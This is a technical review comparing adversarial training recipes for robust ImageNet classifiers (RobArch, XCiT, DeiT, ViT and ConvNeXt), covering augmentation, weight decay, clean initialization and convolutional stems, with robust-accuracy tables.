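Design and training contributed about equally to RobArch-S's robustness, and their effects nearly add up. Under ten-step PGD, ResNet-50 reached 30.4% accuracy with the short recipe (30 training passes) and 39.7% with the full one (360 passes), while RobArch-S reached 39.9% and 48.2%. RobArch-S with the short recipe thus matched ResNet-50 with the full one, though each RobArch-S pass probably takes more computation.

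Model size mattered less than the redesign over the range that Peng and colleagues tested. Quadrupling the parameters, from RobArch-S to RobArch-L, added 4.8 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, about half the gain from the redesign at constant size. The redesigned RobArch-S also beat a Wide ResNet with almost five times as many parameters.

Other changes to ResNet-50 can work about as well as RobArch's. Croce and Hein used GELU, a patch stem and convolutions that each filter a single channel. In a short single-step run, GELU alone raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points (15 images out of 1,000) and the patch stem alone slightly lowered it, but together they raised it by 5.3 points. With longer training, the modified network reached 44.0%, practically the same as RobArch-S, even though Peng and colleagues had found patches inferior to overlapping filters. It was initialized from a network trained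 on clean images, which may have helped.

Changing only the training can help as much as either redesign. Singh and colleagues raised an unmodified ConvNeXt-T from 37.1% to 48.6% by starting from a clean-trained network, adding heavy augmentation and training for 300 epochs instead of 50. The network, which has about 29 million parameters, came within half a point of RobArch-L.

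## The first recipes for vision transformers

In 2021 and 2022, three groups worked out how to train vision transformers adversarially on ImageNet, but they gave conflicting advice about data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images. Bai and colleagues gradually increased the strength of the augmentation. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) removed most of it. Rebuffi and colleagues used heavy augmentation from the first epoch and got the highest robust accuracy of the three, but they also trained a much larger network for longer.

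Augmentation matters more for transformers than for convolutional networks. A convolutional network starts with a bias towards local patterns that can appear anywhere in the image. A transformer has to learn such regularities from data, and it overfits on ImageNet-1K without help. The standard recipe for ordinary training therefore adds four kinds of heavy augmentation. MixUp blends two images and their labels:

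$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2$$

Mixup with λ = 0.7 blends a dog image and a car image into one labelled 70% dog and 30% car. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, such as rotations and brightness changes, and Random Erasing blanks out part of the image. In adversarial training, the attack then perturbs the augmented image. Light augmentation consists only of random crops, horizontal flips and colour jitter.

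### A matched comparison with ResNet-50

Several early studies concluded that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues objected that these studies compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B more than three times its size, and often trained the two on different data or for different lengths of time. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT-S with a training recipe designed for ImageNet alone. DeiT-S has about 22 million parameters, slightly fewer than ResNet-50. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, DeiT-S reached 76.8% clean accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%.

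With single-step adversarial training at 4/255, ResNet-50 trained normally but DeiT-S collapsed, reaching only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. The DeiT-S recipe included RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. Bai and colleagues blamed over-regularisation, arguing that images that were distorted or blended and then attacked were too hard for the network to learn from. They solved the problem by increasing the augmentation over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's distortion strength from 1 to 9, which raised accuracy under the same attack to about 44%.

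They also tried training DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe, which uses no heavy augmentation and replaces the AdamW optimiser with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Training was stable, but clean accuracy fell from 66.5% to 59.9% and accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. They suspected both changes, because the transformer overfits without heavy augmentation and SGD handles the very uneven gradients in attention layers worse than AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. The experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the lighter augmentation.

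The transformer recipe did not suit ResNet-50 either. AdamW made its adversarial training collapse, and heavy augmentation made it unstable. Only the GELU activation transferred successfully, and it was enough to close the gap with DeiT-S. With GELU, ResNet-50 reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, within 0.01 points of DeiT-S.

The two networks tie only under the kind of attack used in training. Singh and colleagues later tested them with attacks that neither had been trained on. Under l2 attacks of radius 2, the transformer kept 41.4% accuracy and the ResNet 18.2%. Under l1 attacks of radius 75, the transformer kept 21.8% and the ResNet 3.9%. Heavy augmentation is probably not the main reason for the transformer's advantage, since a ViT-S that Singh and colleagues trained with random crops alone kept 35.5% under the l2 attacks and 15.1% under the l1 attacks.

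Bai and colleagues made two further comparisons without adversarial training. Against an attack that pastes textured patches onto the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but adding CutMix and RandAugment to the ResNet's training raised its accuracy to 52.4%. On unusual images, such as stylised or corrupted photographs, the transformer kept its advantage when both models were trained with the same recipe. Bai and colleagues attributed this advantage to self-attention, though *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) traced part of it to other features of the transformer design.

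### Why XCiT

Debenedetti and colleagues had a similar problem with XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters. With ordinary training, it reaches 82.0% clean accuracy, compared with 76.0% for ResNet-50. But when they trained it adversarially with the standard transformer recipe, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 28.7%, compared with 35.5% for the ResNet-50 with GELU.

To find a better recipe with a manageable amount of compute, they trained 32 networks on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. They measured robust accuracy using only AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack.

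They first compared three transformers of similar size. DeiT-S reached 33.3%, CaiT-S12 35.8% and XCiT-S12 54.8%. CaiT changes how the network collects information for its final decision. An ordinary ViT adds a class token to the patch tokens at the start and reads the answer from it at the end, while CaiT adds that token only for the last two blocks, where it attends to the patches and they stay fixed. XCiT keeps this design and also changes the attention in the earlier blocks. Ordinary attention and XCiT's cross-covariance attention are, respectively:

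$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V\qquad\text{and}\qquad V\,\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\hat{K}^{T}\hat{Q}}{\tau}\right)$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are learned transformations of the tokens, each with one row per token and one column per channel, and *d* is the number of channels. *QK*<sup>T</sup> compares tokens, whereas XCiT scales *K* and *Q* to unit length and uses their product to compare channels. The constant τ is learned.

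XCiT's 21-point lead over DeiT-S disappeared on full ImageNet. With the standard recipe, XCiT-S12 reached 28.7%, below the 32.7% that Debenedetti and colleagues measured for DeiT-S, and XCiT moved ahead only after they changed the recipe. The comparison also did not isolate the effect of cross-covariance attention, because XCiT has small convolutions in its blocks and a convolutional stem, which was later found to improve robustness in other networks.

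### Testing the recipe on 100 classes

The remaining tests used XCiT-N12, which has only 3 million parameters. The first change was to warm up the radius, so that the network meets weak attacks before strong ones. In epoch *t* of a warm-up lasting *T* epochs, the radius is

$$\varepsilon_t=\varepsilon\,\min\left(\frac{t}{T},\,1\right)$$

Robust accuracy was 30.5% without a warm-up, 33.8% with ten epochs and 34.9% with twenty. Thirty epochs gave no further gain.

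Debenedetti and colleagues then tried all sixteen combinations of the four heavy augmentations, always on top of light augmentation. The table shows seven of these combinations.

| Added to light augmentation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.8% | 39.2% |
| Random Erasing | 67.3% | 39.2% |
| MixUp | 61.0% | 38.6% |
| RandAugment | 65.3% | 37.6% |
| CutMix | 61.6% | 36.3% |
| All four | 56.0% | 35.4% |
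| CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing | 55.6% | 32.4% |

On average across all sixteen runs, CutMix and RandAugment each lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 points, and Random Erasing lowered it by half a point. MixUp raised it by 0.6 points, because it helped whenever CutMix was also used. Clean accuracy fell more, by almost 11 points when all four methods were used.

A network this small has little spare capacity, so easier training images were likely to do better in this test. Debenedetti and colleagues offer a similar explanation, suggesting that adversarial training already needs a larger network than ordinary training and that heavy augmentation uses up capacity without an equal benefit in generalisation.

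The last test varied weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update and so discourages overfitting. A value of 0.5, ten times the usual setting for XCiT, gave 42.0% robust accuracy, compared with 38.7% to 40.9% for the six other values. Debenedetti and colleagues think stronger weight decay replaces some of the regularisation lost by removing heavy augmentation.

### The light recipe on full ImageNet

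The final recipe has the following settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Length | 110 epochs |
| Optimiser | AdamW with weight decay 0.5 |
| Batch size | 512 (more for the larger networks) |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0005 at batch size 512, scaled in proportion to batch size |
| Learning-rate schedule | 10 epochs of warm-up from 0.000005, cosine decay to 0.00005, 10 epochs of cool-down |
| Attack | one FGSM step from a random start |
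| Radius | rises linearly to 4/255 over the first 10 epochs |
| Augmentation | random resized crops, horizontal flips, colour jitter |
| Final network | the epoch with the highest FGSM accuracy on the test set |

The radius warm-up lasts ten epochs instead of twenty because an epoch of full ImageNet has about ten times as many images. Choosing the final epoch by its accuracy on test images slightly inflates the reported results, though the attack used to choose it is much weaker than AutoAttack.

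XCiT-S12 reached 41.8% robust accuracy with this recipe, 13.1 points more than with the standard one, and its clean accuracy rose slightly to 72.3%. Debenedetti and colleagues added the changes one at a time and found that the radius warm-up raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points, lighter augmentation by 9.4 and stronger weight decay by 3.0. The warm-up had seemed at least as important as the augmentation on 100 classes with the tiny network.

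The same recipe improved three other networks, including PoolFormer, which replaces attention with averaging over neighbouring patches. The last two columns show clean accuracy after ordinary training with each set of augmentation and weight-decay settings.

| Network | Robust, standard recipe | Robust, light recipe | Ordinary training, standard settings | Ordinary training, light settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
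| XCiT-S12 | 28.7% | 41.8% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| DeiT-S | 32.7% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | collapsed | 44.4% | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.1% | 34.7% | 76.8% | 75.7% |

All four networks did better with the standard settings in ordinary training but worse with them in adversarial training. The size of the difference varied widely. PoolFormer gained only 0.6 points from the light recipe, perhaps because it kept the usual weight decay of 0.05 after training had collapsed at 0.5. ConvNeXt-T collapsed under heavy augmentation even with a radius warm-up, so weak early attacks are not always enough to stabilise training. With the light recipe it became the most robust of the four, although it is a convolutional network and the recipe had been tuned on a transformer.

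Larger versions of XCiT did better still. XCiT-M12, with 46 million parameters, reached 45.2% robust accuracy. XCiT-L12, with 104 million, at first reached only 43.8%. It was slightly ahead of XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD but fell behind under AutoAttack's stronger cross-entropy attack, which suggests mild gradient masking. Debenedetti and colleagues trained it again with two attack steps instead of one, and its robust accuracy rose to 47.6%, the highest on RobustBench at the time. Its clean accuracy was 73.8%, about nine points below the same network after ordinary training. Single-step training also failed for XCiT-S12 at a radius of 8/255, where label leaking returned. Training with two steps gave 25.0% robust accuracy at that radius.

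### How strong the training attack is

Debenedetti and colleagues looked for the reason in the attack. A single step may come closer to the worst perturbation on some networks than on others. They compared the loss that a *k*-step attack reaches with the loss after 200 steps:

$$d_k=\frac{L(x+\delta_k)-L(x+\delta_{200})}{L(x+\delta_{200})}$$

If one step raises the loss to 1.8 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, *d*<sub>1</sub> is −0.1, so the single step falls 10% short. Throughout training, the shortfall was smaller for XCiT-S12 with the light recipe than for the ResNet-50 with GELU. ConvNeXt also had a small shortfall. For XCiT-S12 with heavy augmentation, single-step attacks were extremely weak, even with the radius warm-up.

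Their explanation is that training against stronger attacks makes a network more robust. The reverse could also be true, since a robust network tends to have a smoother loss, and a single-step attack works better on a smooth loss. In either case, heavy augmentation worked poorly with a single-step attack, and they did not test whether more attack steps would have fixed the standard recipe on XCiT-S12.

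### A larger transformer with heavy augmentation

Rebuffi and colleagues mainly wanted to use adversarial images to raise clean accuracy, but the network they trained only on adversarial images for comparison set a new record. It was a ViT-B/16 with 86 million parameters, and its recipe came from earlier work on ordinary training.

Training lasted 300 epochs from random weights, with AdamW, a weight decay of 0.3 and batches of 4,096 images. The learning rate rose for 20 epochs and then decayed on a cosine schedule. Augmentation consisted of MixUp, CutMix, random crops and RandAugment, which applied two distortions at magnitude 9 with a probability of 0.5. The recipe also used label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct label and spreads it over all classes, and stochastic depth, which skips some blocks at random during training. The final network used a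 running average of the weights. Each attack took two PGD steps of 2.5/255 at the full radius of 4/255.

The network reached 76.9% clean accuracy and 56.2% under 40-step PGD. Its accuracy fell to 54.2% under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted, an attack that targets many wrong classes in turn. Singh and colleagues list it at 53.5% under AutoAttack on the 5,000 RobustBench images, 5.9 points above XCiT-L12.

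Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that large models still benefit from strong augmentation in adversarial training. Their result shows that heavy augmentation is compatible with high robustness, but not that it helps, because they did not report a ViT-B trained the same way with light augmentation. Their ViT-B run also took 900 training passes, compared with 330 for XCiT-L12, and about two and a half times as much arithmetic in total.

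The adapters of the paper's title are the few parameters that differ between clean and adversarial images, such as the scales and offsets in the ResNet-50 experiments. For a ViT, a separate class token for each kind of image was enough, which adds only 768 parameters. In its best setting, the network reached 83.8% clean accuracy with the clean token, about a point more than after ordinary training. With the adversarial token, its accuracy under the combined attack was 49.6%. Instead of choosing a token for each test image, a user can take a weighted average of the two, and the weighting sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Averaging does not work for two separately trained networks. Moving the weights of the adversarially trained ViT-B a tenth of the way towards those of an ordinarily trained one reduced its robust accuracy from 56.2% to 8.6%.

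### The conflict over augmentation

Each group's advice came from a different network and schedule.

| | Bai and colleagues | Debenedetti and colleagues | Rebuffi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | DeiT-S | XCiT-S12 | ViT-B/16 |
| Parameters | 22 million | 26 million | 86 million |
| Epochs | 100 | 110 | 300 |
| Attack steps | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Training passes | 200 | 220 | 900 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
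| Other warm-up | augmentation, 10 epochs | radius, 10 epochs | none |
| Augmentation | heavy, introduced gradually | light | heavy from the start |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| AutoAttack | 35.5% | 41.8% | 53.5% |

DeiT-S is the only network on which two of the recipes can be compared directly. Debenedetti and colleagues reached 37.9% with light augmentation, 2.4 points more than Bai and colleagues with gradually increasing heavy augmentation. But the figure from Bai and colleagues is for all 50,000 validation images, while the one from Debenedetti and colleagues is for the 5,000 on RobustBench. On those 5,000 images, Singh and colleagues measured 36.6% for the network from Bai and colleagues, which cuts the difference to 1.3 points, or 66 images. The two runs also differed in weight decay and radius warm-up, so light augmentation may account for even less than that.

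The collapse that started the dispute is also less clearly due to augmentation than it first seemed. Debenedetti and colleagues trained DeiT-S with heavy augmentation from the first epoch, and it reached 32.7% without collapsing. They suspect that their longer learning-rate warm-up prevented a collapse. Singh and colleagues similarly note that the 300-epoch run of ViT-B allowed a gentler warm-up. A network with random weights seems most likely to collapse in the first few epochs, when it faces large updates, full-strength attacks and heavily altered images at once. Each of the three groups reduced at least one of these.

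Model size probably also matters. If heavy augmentation uses up capacity, a network with 86 million parameters can handle more of it than one with 3 million, and a 300-epoch run gives it more time to learn from the altered images. None of the three groups tested this by varying augmentation at several model sizes while keeping the type of network, schedule and attack the same. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) examined augmentation and training length together, but only on small datasets. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues later made heavy augmentation work for small networks too, by starting from weights trained on clean images.

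## Clean initialization, convolutional stems and heavy augmentation in ConvNeXt and ViT

The first transformer recipes all started from random weights. In 2023, Singh and colleagues started from networks that already classified clean ImageNet photographs well. This clean initialization let them use heavy augmentation from the first epoch, even on networks with fewer than 30 million parameters. They also replaced the patch stem with a few small convolutions and trained for longer. Together, these changes raised robust accuracy from 37.1% to 49.5% for ConvNeXt-T and from 31.8% to 48.1% for ViT-S.

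For ConvNeXt-T, nearly all of that gain came from the training. The new stem mattered far more under l1 and l2 attacks, which none of the networks were trained against, and nobody has a good explanation for this difference.

### The two stems, layer by layer

Xiao and colleagues (2021) introduced the convolutional stem for transformers in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*. They suspected that a ViT is hard to train because of its patch stem, a single layer of 16×16 filters that move 16 pixels at a time. Convolutional networks usually begin with small, overlapping filters instead. They replaced the patch stem with a stack of 3×3 convolutions and removed one transformer block to keep the computation equal. In ordinary training, the new network converged faster, worked with either SGD or AdamW, and gained one to two points of accuracy.

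Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training, so Singh and colleagues tested whether the same stem would help there. Their ViT-S stem has four 3×3 convolutions with stride 2. These shrink the grid from 224 pixels across to 112, 56, 28 and 14, while the channels increase from 48 to 96, 192 and 384. The output has the same shape as the patch stem's 196 tokens. Layer normalisation and GELU follow each convolution, replacing the batch normalisation and ReLU used by Xiao and colleagues. Singh and colleagues didn't remove a transformer block to compensate, so the stem adds 8% to the network's computation and 3% to its parameters.

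Four overlapping convolutions compute each token from a 31 by 31 pixel window instead of a separate patch, and neighbouring windows overlap by almost half.

ConvNeXt uses 4×4 patches, so its convolutional stem can halve the resolution only twice before the first stage. The stem does this with two 3×3 convolutions of stride two, again with layer normalisation and GELU after each. Each output position covers a 7×7-pixel window. This stem increases ConvNeXt-T's computation by 3% and adds almost no parameters. ConvNeXt-B's stem has a third convolution that keeps the resolution unchanged, and its three layers have 64, 96 and 128 channels.

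### Where the clean weights came from

Singh and colleagues downloaded weights for most networks with patch stems from timm, a public library of trained image models. No such weights existed for their versions with convolutional stems, so they copied the downloaded weights into every layer after the stem, gave the stem random weights, and trained the whole network on clean images with heavy augmentation. They trained the small networks for 100 epochs and the larger ones for 50. The clean accuracy of these networks came within 0.5 to 1.1 points of the originals.

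Adversarial training then used two steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, at 4/255. The optimiser was AdamW with a weight decay of 0.05, and the learning rate peaked at 0.001 after ten epochs in short runs and twenty in long ones. Singh and colleagues chose the final checkpoint on 4,000 images outside the RobustBench set, so the choice didn't inflate their scores.

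### Adding one change at a time

The basic run trains for 50 epochs from random weights, with random crops as the only augmentation. Each later row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The l2 attacks have a radius of 2 and the l1 attacks a radius of 75.

| Network | Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | Basic | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
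| | + clean initialization | 69.4% | 41.6% | 42.4% | 18.9% |
| | + heavy augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| | + 300 epochs | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | Basic | 64.2% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| | + clean initialization | 69.1% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 19.7% |
| | + heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 24.6% |
| | + 300 epochs | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
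| ViT-S, patch stem | Basic | 61.5% | 31.8% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| | + clean initialization | 66.8% | 39.1% | 34.5% | 12.6% |
| | + heavy augmentation | 65.2% | 39.2% | 37.3% | 16.2% |
| | + 300 epochs | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | Basic | 62.8% | 34.4% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| | + clean initialization | 71.2% | 44.3% | 47.1% | 23.2% |
| | + heavy augmentation | 69.9% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 25.9% |
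| | + 300 epochs | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

Clean initialization added about 4.5 points of l-infinity robustness to ConvNeXt-T and 7 to 10 points to ViT-S, which is harder to train from scratch. Heavy augmentation then added about five points to ConvNeXt-T and nothing to ViT-S. With the convolutional stem, ViT-S lost 0.3 points, a difference of only 15 images out of 5,000. Extending the run to 300 epochs added two points to ConvNeXt-T and more than four to ViT-S.

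Singh and colleagues also tested an isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps the constant grid of a ViT but uses convolutions instead of attention. It behaved like the ViT. Augmentation changed its robust accuracy by less than half a point, while longer training added 5.7 points with patches and 3.8 with the convolutional stem. The need for long training therefore seems to be linked to the constant grid rather than to attention.

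They conclude that isotropic networks need longer training to benefit from heavy augmentation. That may be right, but the ablation can't confirm it because the changes were always added in the same order. There is no 300-epoch run with random crops alone, so the extra epochs might have helped ViT-S just as much without the augmentation.

The fixed order also makes it unclear how much clean initialization helps in a long run. In the closest comparison, the ViT-B of Rebuffi and colleagues reached 53.5% in 300 epochs from random weights, while ViT-B with clean initialization and a convolutional stem reached 54.7% in 250 epochs. This 1.2-point difference is smaller than the 2.6 points that the stem alone added to ViT-B in 50-epoch runs, so clean initialization may add very little once a large network trains for long enough.

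The augmentation step also adds label smoothing and a running average of the weights, but neither explains the gain for ConvNeXt-T. Turning label smoothing off changed robust accuracy by 0.1 points at most, and averaging the weights had little or no effect.

### Why a trained network can take heavy augmentation

A network that starts adversarial training from random weights must handle attacks and heavily augmented images while it is still learning to classify. Singh and colleagues could not train ConvNeXt this way, and neither could Debenedetti and colleagues before them. Singh and colleagues say that starting from a clean-trained network eases the first stage of adversarial training because its loss on clean images is already low.

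Most of the starting networks had already trained on heavily augmented images, so only the attack was new when adversarial training began. This earlier heavy augmentation is probably not essential, because the clean ViT-M had trained with a lighter set of three augmentations and still reached 47.2% robust accuracy after 50 epochs of adversarial training with the heavy set.

Experiments on other datasets fit the explanation. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) adversarially fine-tuned clean-trained networks on new tasks, such as identifying aircraft models. Each new task needs a new final layer, which starts from random weights. With the radius fixed at 4/255, a ConvNeXt reached only 7.6% clean accuracy on the aircraft task and 4.5% under attack. Starting with unperturbed images and then gradually raising the radius increased these to 78.4%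 and 38.0%.

The attack had delayed learning. At 4/255, validation accuracy began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech, an easy dataset of varied objects, but only after epoch 30 on the aircraft. The schedule mattered less on easier tasks. On Caltech, the ConvNeXt kept about 61.5% accuracy under attack with or without the schedule, and on dog breeds the schedule lowered accuracy under attack from 31.6% to 26.3%. So clean weights are a safe starting point when the network can already do the task, as on ImageNet, but they don't guarantee success on a hard new task.

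Starting from a better clean network brought no further benefit on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues tried weights pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21k (about 21,000 classes) and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. Robust accuracy changed by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T in 50 epochs, −0.3 in 300 epochs, and −0.4 for ViT-B in 50 epochs. The starting network may matter more when the task changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 fine-tuning configurations on six datasets and found that convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often performed best.

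### Light against heavy augmentation

Singh and colleagues also trained for 50 epochs from clean weights with the light augmentation of Debenedetti and colleagues, which alters images more than random crops alone do. The table gives robust accuracy for the two networks with convolutional stems.

| Augmentation | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Crops, flips and colour jitter | 45.3% | 43.6% |
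| Heavy | 47.5% | 44.0% |

Flips and colour jitter alone produced 3.1 points of ConvNeXt-T's 5.3-point gain. Moving from light to heavy augmentation, a choice on which the earlier groups had differed, added the remaining 2.2 points for ConvNeXt-T but almost nothing for ViT-S.

The recipes also conflict on weight decay. Debenedetti and colleagues favoured a value of 0.5, but in the recipe of Singh and colleagues this lowered robust accuracy from 47.5% to 27.5% for ConvNeXt-T and from 44.0% to 37.2% for ViT-S. A value of 0.005 did about as well as the default of 0.05. Strong weight decay and heavy augmentation together may regularise the network too much, in which case neither setting can be copied without the other.

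### What the recipe costs

Fifty epochs with two attack steps take 150 training passes. ConvNeXt-T with its ordinary patch stem reached 46.5% after those 150 passes, while Debenedetti and colleagues got 44.4% after 220.

This count leaves out the clean training. Xiao and colleagues describe 300 to 400 epochs as typical for a ViT. Adding 300 passes for the downloaded weights and 100 for the new stem raises the total from 150 to 550 passes for a short ViT-S run, and from 900 to 1,300 for a long one. Leaving out the clean training is reasonable for budgeting, because anyone who can download suitable weights avoids most of it.

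The basic run is a less reasonable baseline for judging how much clean initialization helps. The clean-initialized networks had much more total training than the randomly initialized ones, whose results were weak. ConvNeXt-T reached 37.1% in the basic run, seven points less than Debenedetti and colleagues got from random weights with a longer run and light augmentation. The 50-epoch run, which used similar augmentation, clean weights and a convolutional stem, reached 45.3%, only about one point more than theirs. The two recipes differ in other ways, but much of the ablation's apparent gain from clean initialization is probably due to the baseline's short training.

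Stronger attacks explain little of the overall gain. The table compares different numbers of attack steps for networks with the convolutional stem.

| Network | Epochs | Attack steps | Training passes | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 1 | 100 | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 | 2 | 150 | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 2 | 900 | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 72.7% | 50.2% |
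| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 2 | 750 | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 250 | 3 | 1,000 | 75.2% | 56.3% |

Using three attack steps instead of two increases the number of adversarial training passes by a third. It raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points for ConvNeXt-T and 0.1 points for ConvNeXt-B, but lowered ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Singh and colleagues regard two steps as a good compromise. The type of attack made about as much difference as the number of steps. When ConvNeXt-T with patches was trained for 50 epochs, two steps of PGD gave 45.4% robust accuracy and two steps of APGD gave 46.5%, but clean accuracy was 1.8 points higher with PGD.

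### Attacks the networks had not met

After 300 epochs, the convolutional stem, which changes only the first few layers, had greatly improved robustness to l2 and l1 attacks. It raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by 10.4 points under l2 attacks and 9.6 under l1 attacks, but by only 0.9 under l-infinity attacks. ViT-S gained 12.9, 11.6 and 4.1 points respectively.

For ConvNeXt-T, though, the stem's effect depends on the training. With clean initialization and random crops, the patch-stem and convolutional-stem versions both had 42.4% accuracy under l2 attacks. Heavy augmentation lowered the patch version to 38.1% and raised the convolutional one to 47.8%. Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T, which has a patch stem and was trained with light augmentation, reached 45.3%. So a patch stem doesn't always hurt l2 robustness, but in ConvNeXt-T it seems to combine badly with heavy augmentation.

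Singh and colleagues tried several stems on ConvNeXt-T to find out which stem features matter. In these runs, the convolutional stems started from random weights and the rest of the network from weights pretrained on clean images.

| Stem of ConvNeXt-T | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 patches | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| 7×7, stride 4 | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| 7×7, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
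| 5×5, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3×3, stride 2, then 3×3, stride 2 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

Overlap can't fully explain the convolutional stem's advantage. A single 7×7 filter with a stride of four covers the same windows as two 3×3 filters with a stride of two, yet it did barely better than patches under l2 attacks. Small first filters seem to explain the advantage better, although the difference between 5×5 and 3×3 became negligible once both stems had clean training. In ViT-S, a stem that began with a 7×7 filter did as well as the 3×3 design under l2 attacks and five points better under l1 attacks. It did three points worse under l-infinity attacks, so Singh and colleagues kept the 3×3 design.

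In an earlier experiment, Croce and Hein replaced the ordinary convolutional stem of a ResNet-50 with patches, and accuracy under l2 attacks rose from 16.7% to 35.4%. They conjectured that patches help by splitting the image into small separate groups of pixels. The l2 length of a perturbation can be up to 388 times its l-infinity size for a whole ImageNet image, but only about 7 times for a 4-by-4 colour patch. The two threat models are therefore more alike within a patch, so training against one should help more against the other. This may explain the ResNet-50 result, but it doesn't explain why overlapping convolutions do better than patches in ConvNeXt and ViT.

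Parts of the network far from the stem affect l2 robustness too. Layer Scale is a learned multiplier on each channel of a block's output. Croce and Hein found that removing it from ConvNeXt-T raised accuracy under l2 attacks from 29.5% to 36.7% but lowered l-infinity robustness by 1.4 points.

Another possible explanation for the convolutional stem's effect is that it reduces aliasing, the distortion that appears when a network keeps too few samples of a finely detailed signal. If a layer keeps every second pixel, an attacker can change the kept pixels and use the discarded ones to hide the change. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, added blurring and modified activations to reduce aliasing. Combined with adversarial training, these changes improved robustness to l2 attacks and reduced robustness to l-infinity attacks little or not at all,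 which is similar to the stem's effect on ConvNeXt-T. But this explanation remains a guess, because they tested VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the stem's strided 3×3 convolutions don't necessarily blur anything.

The benefit also varies between networks and kinds of robustness. Replacing the convolutional stem of InternImage, a newer convolutional network, with patches left its l-infinity robustness at 47.0% and lowered its robustness by only 1.3 points under l2 attacks and 1.4 under l1 attacks. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* reports that, in ordinary training, a convolutional stem raised a ViT-S's clean accuracy but helped less than patches on unusual images. Singh and colleagues list the stem's effect on robustness to l1 and l2 attacks as an open question.

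### Larger networks

All the networks in the next table were initialized from clean weights and trained with heavy augmentation and two attack steps. ViT-M has 39 million parameters, ConvNeXt-S has 50 million, and the two B models have 87 to 89 million.

| Network | Stem | Epochs | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-M | Patch | 50 | 71.7% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| ViT-M | Convolutional | 50 | 72.4% | 48.8% | 50.6% | 28.1% |
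| ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 50 | 74.1% | 52.3% | 43.8% | 19.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 50 | 74.1% | 52.4% | 50.9% | 25.6% |
| ViT-B | Patch | 50 | 73.3% | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B | Convolutional | 50 | 74.4% | 52.6% | 54.4% | 31.2% |
| ViT-B | Convolutional | 250 | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Patch | 50 | 75.6% | 54.3% | 48.5% | 23.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 50 | 75.3% | 54.4% | 50.1% | 24.8% |
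| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 250 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |

With a third attack step, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.3%, beating the previous record of Rebuffi and colleagues by 2.8 points. The stem contributed almost nothing to this result. In the 50-epoch runs, adding it to ConvNeXt-B increased the number of images classified correctly under l-infinity attack by only two out of 5,000. At about the same time, another group came within half a point of the record using Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B without the new stem.

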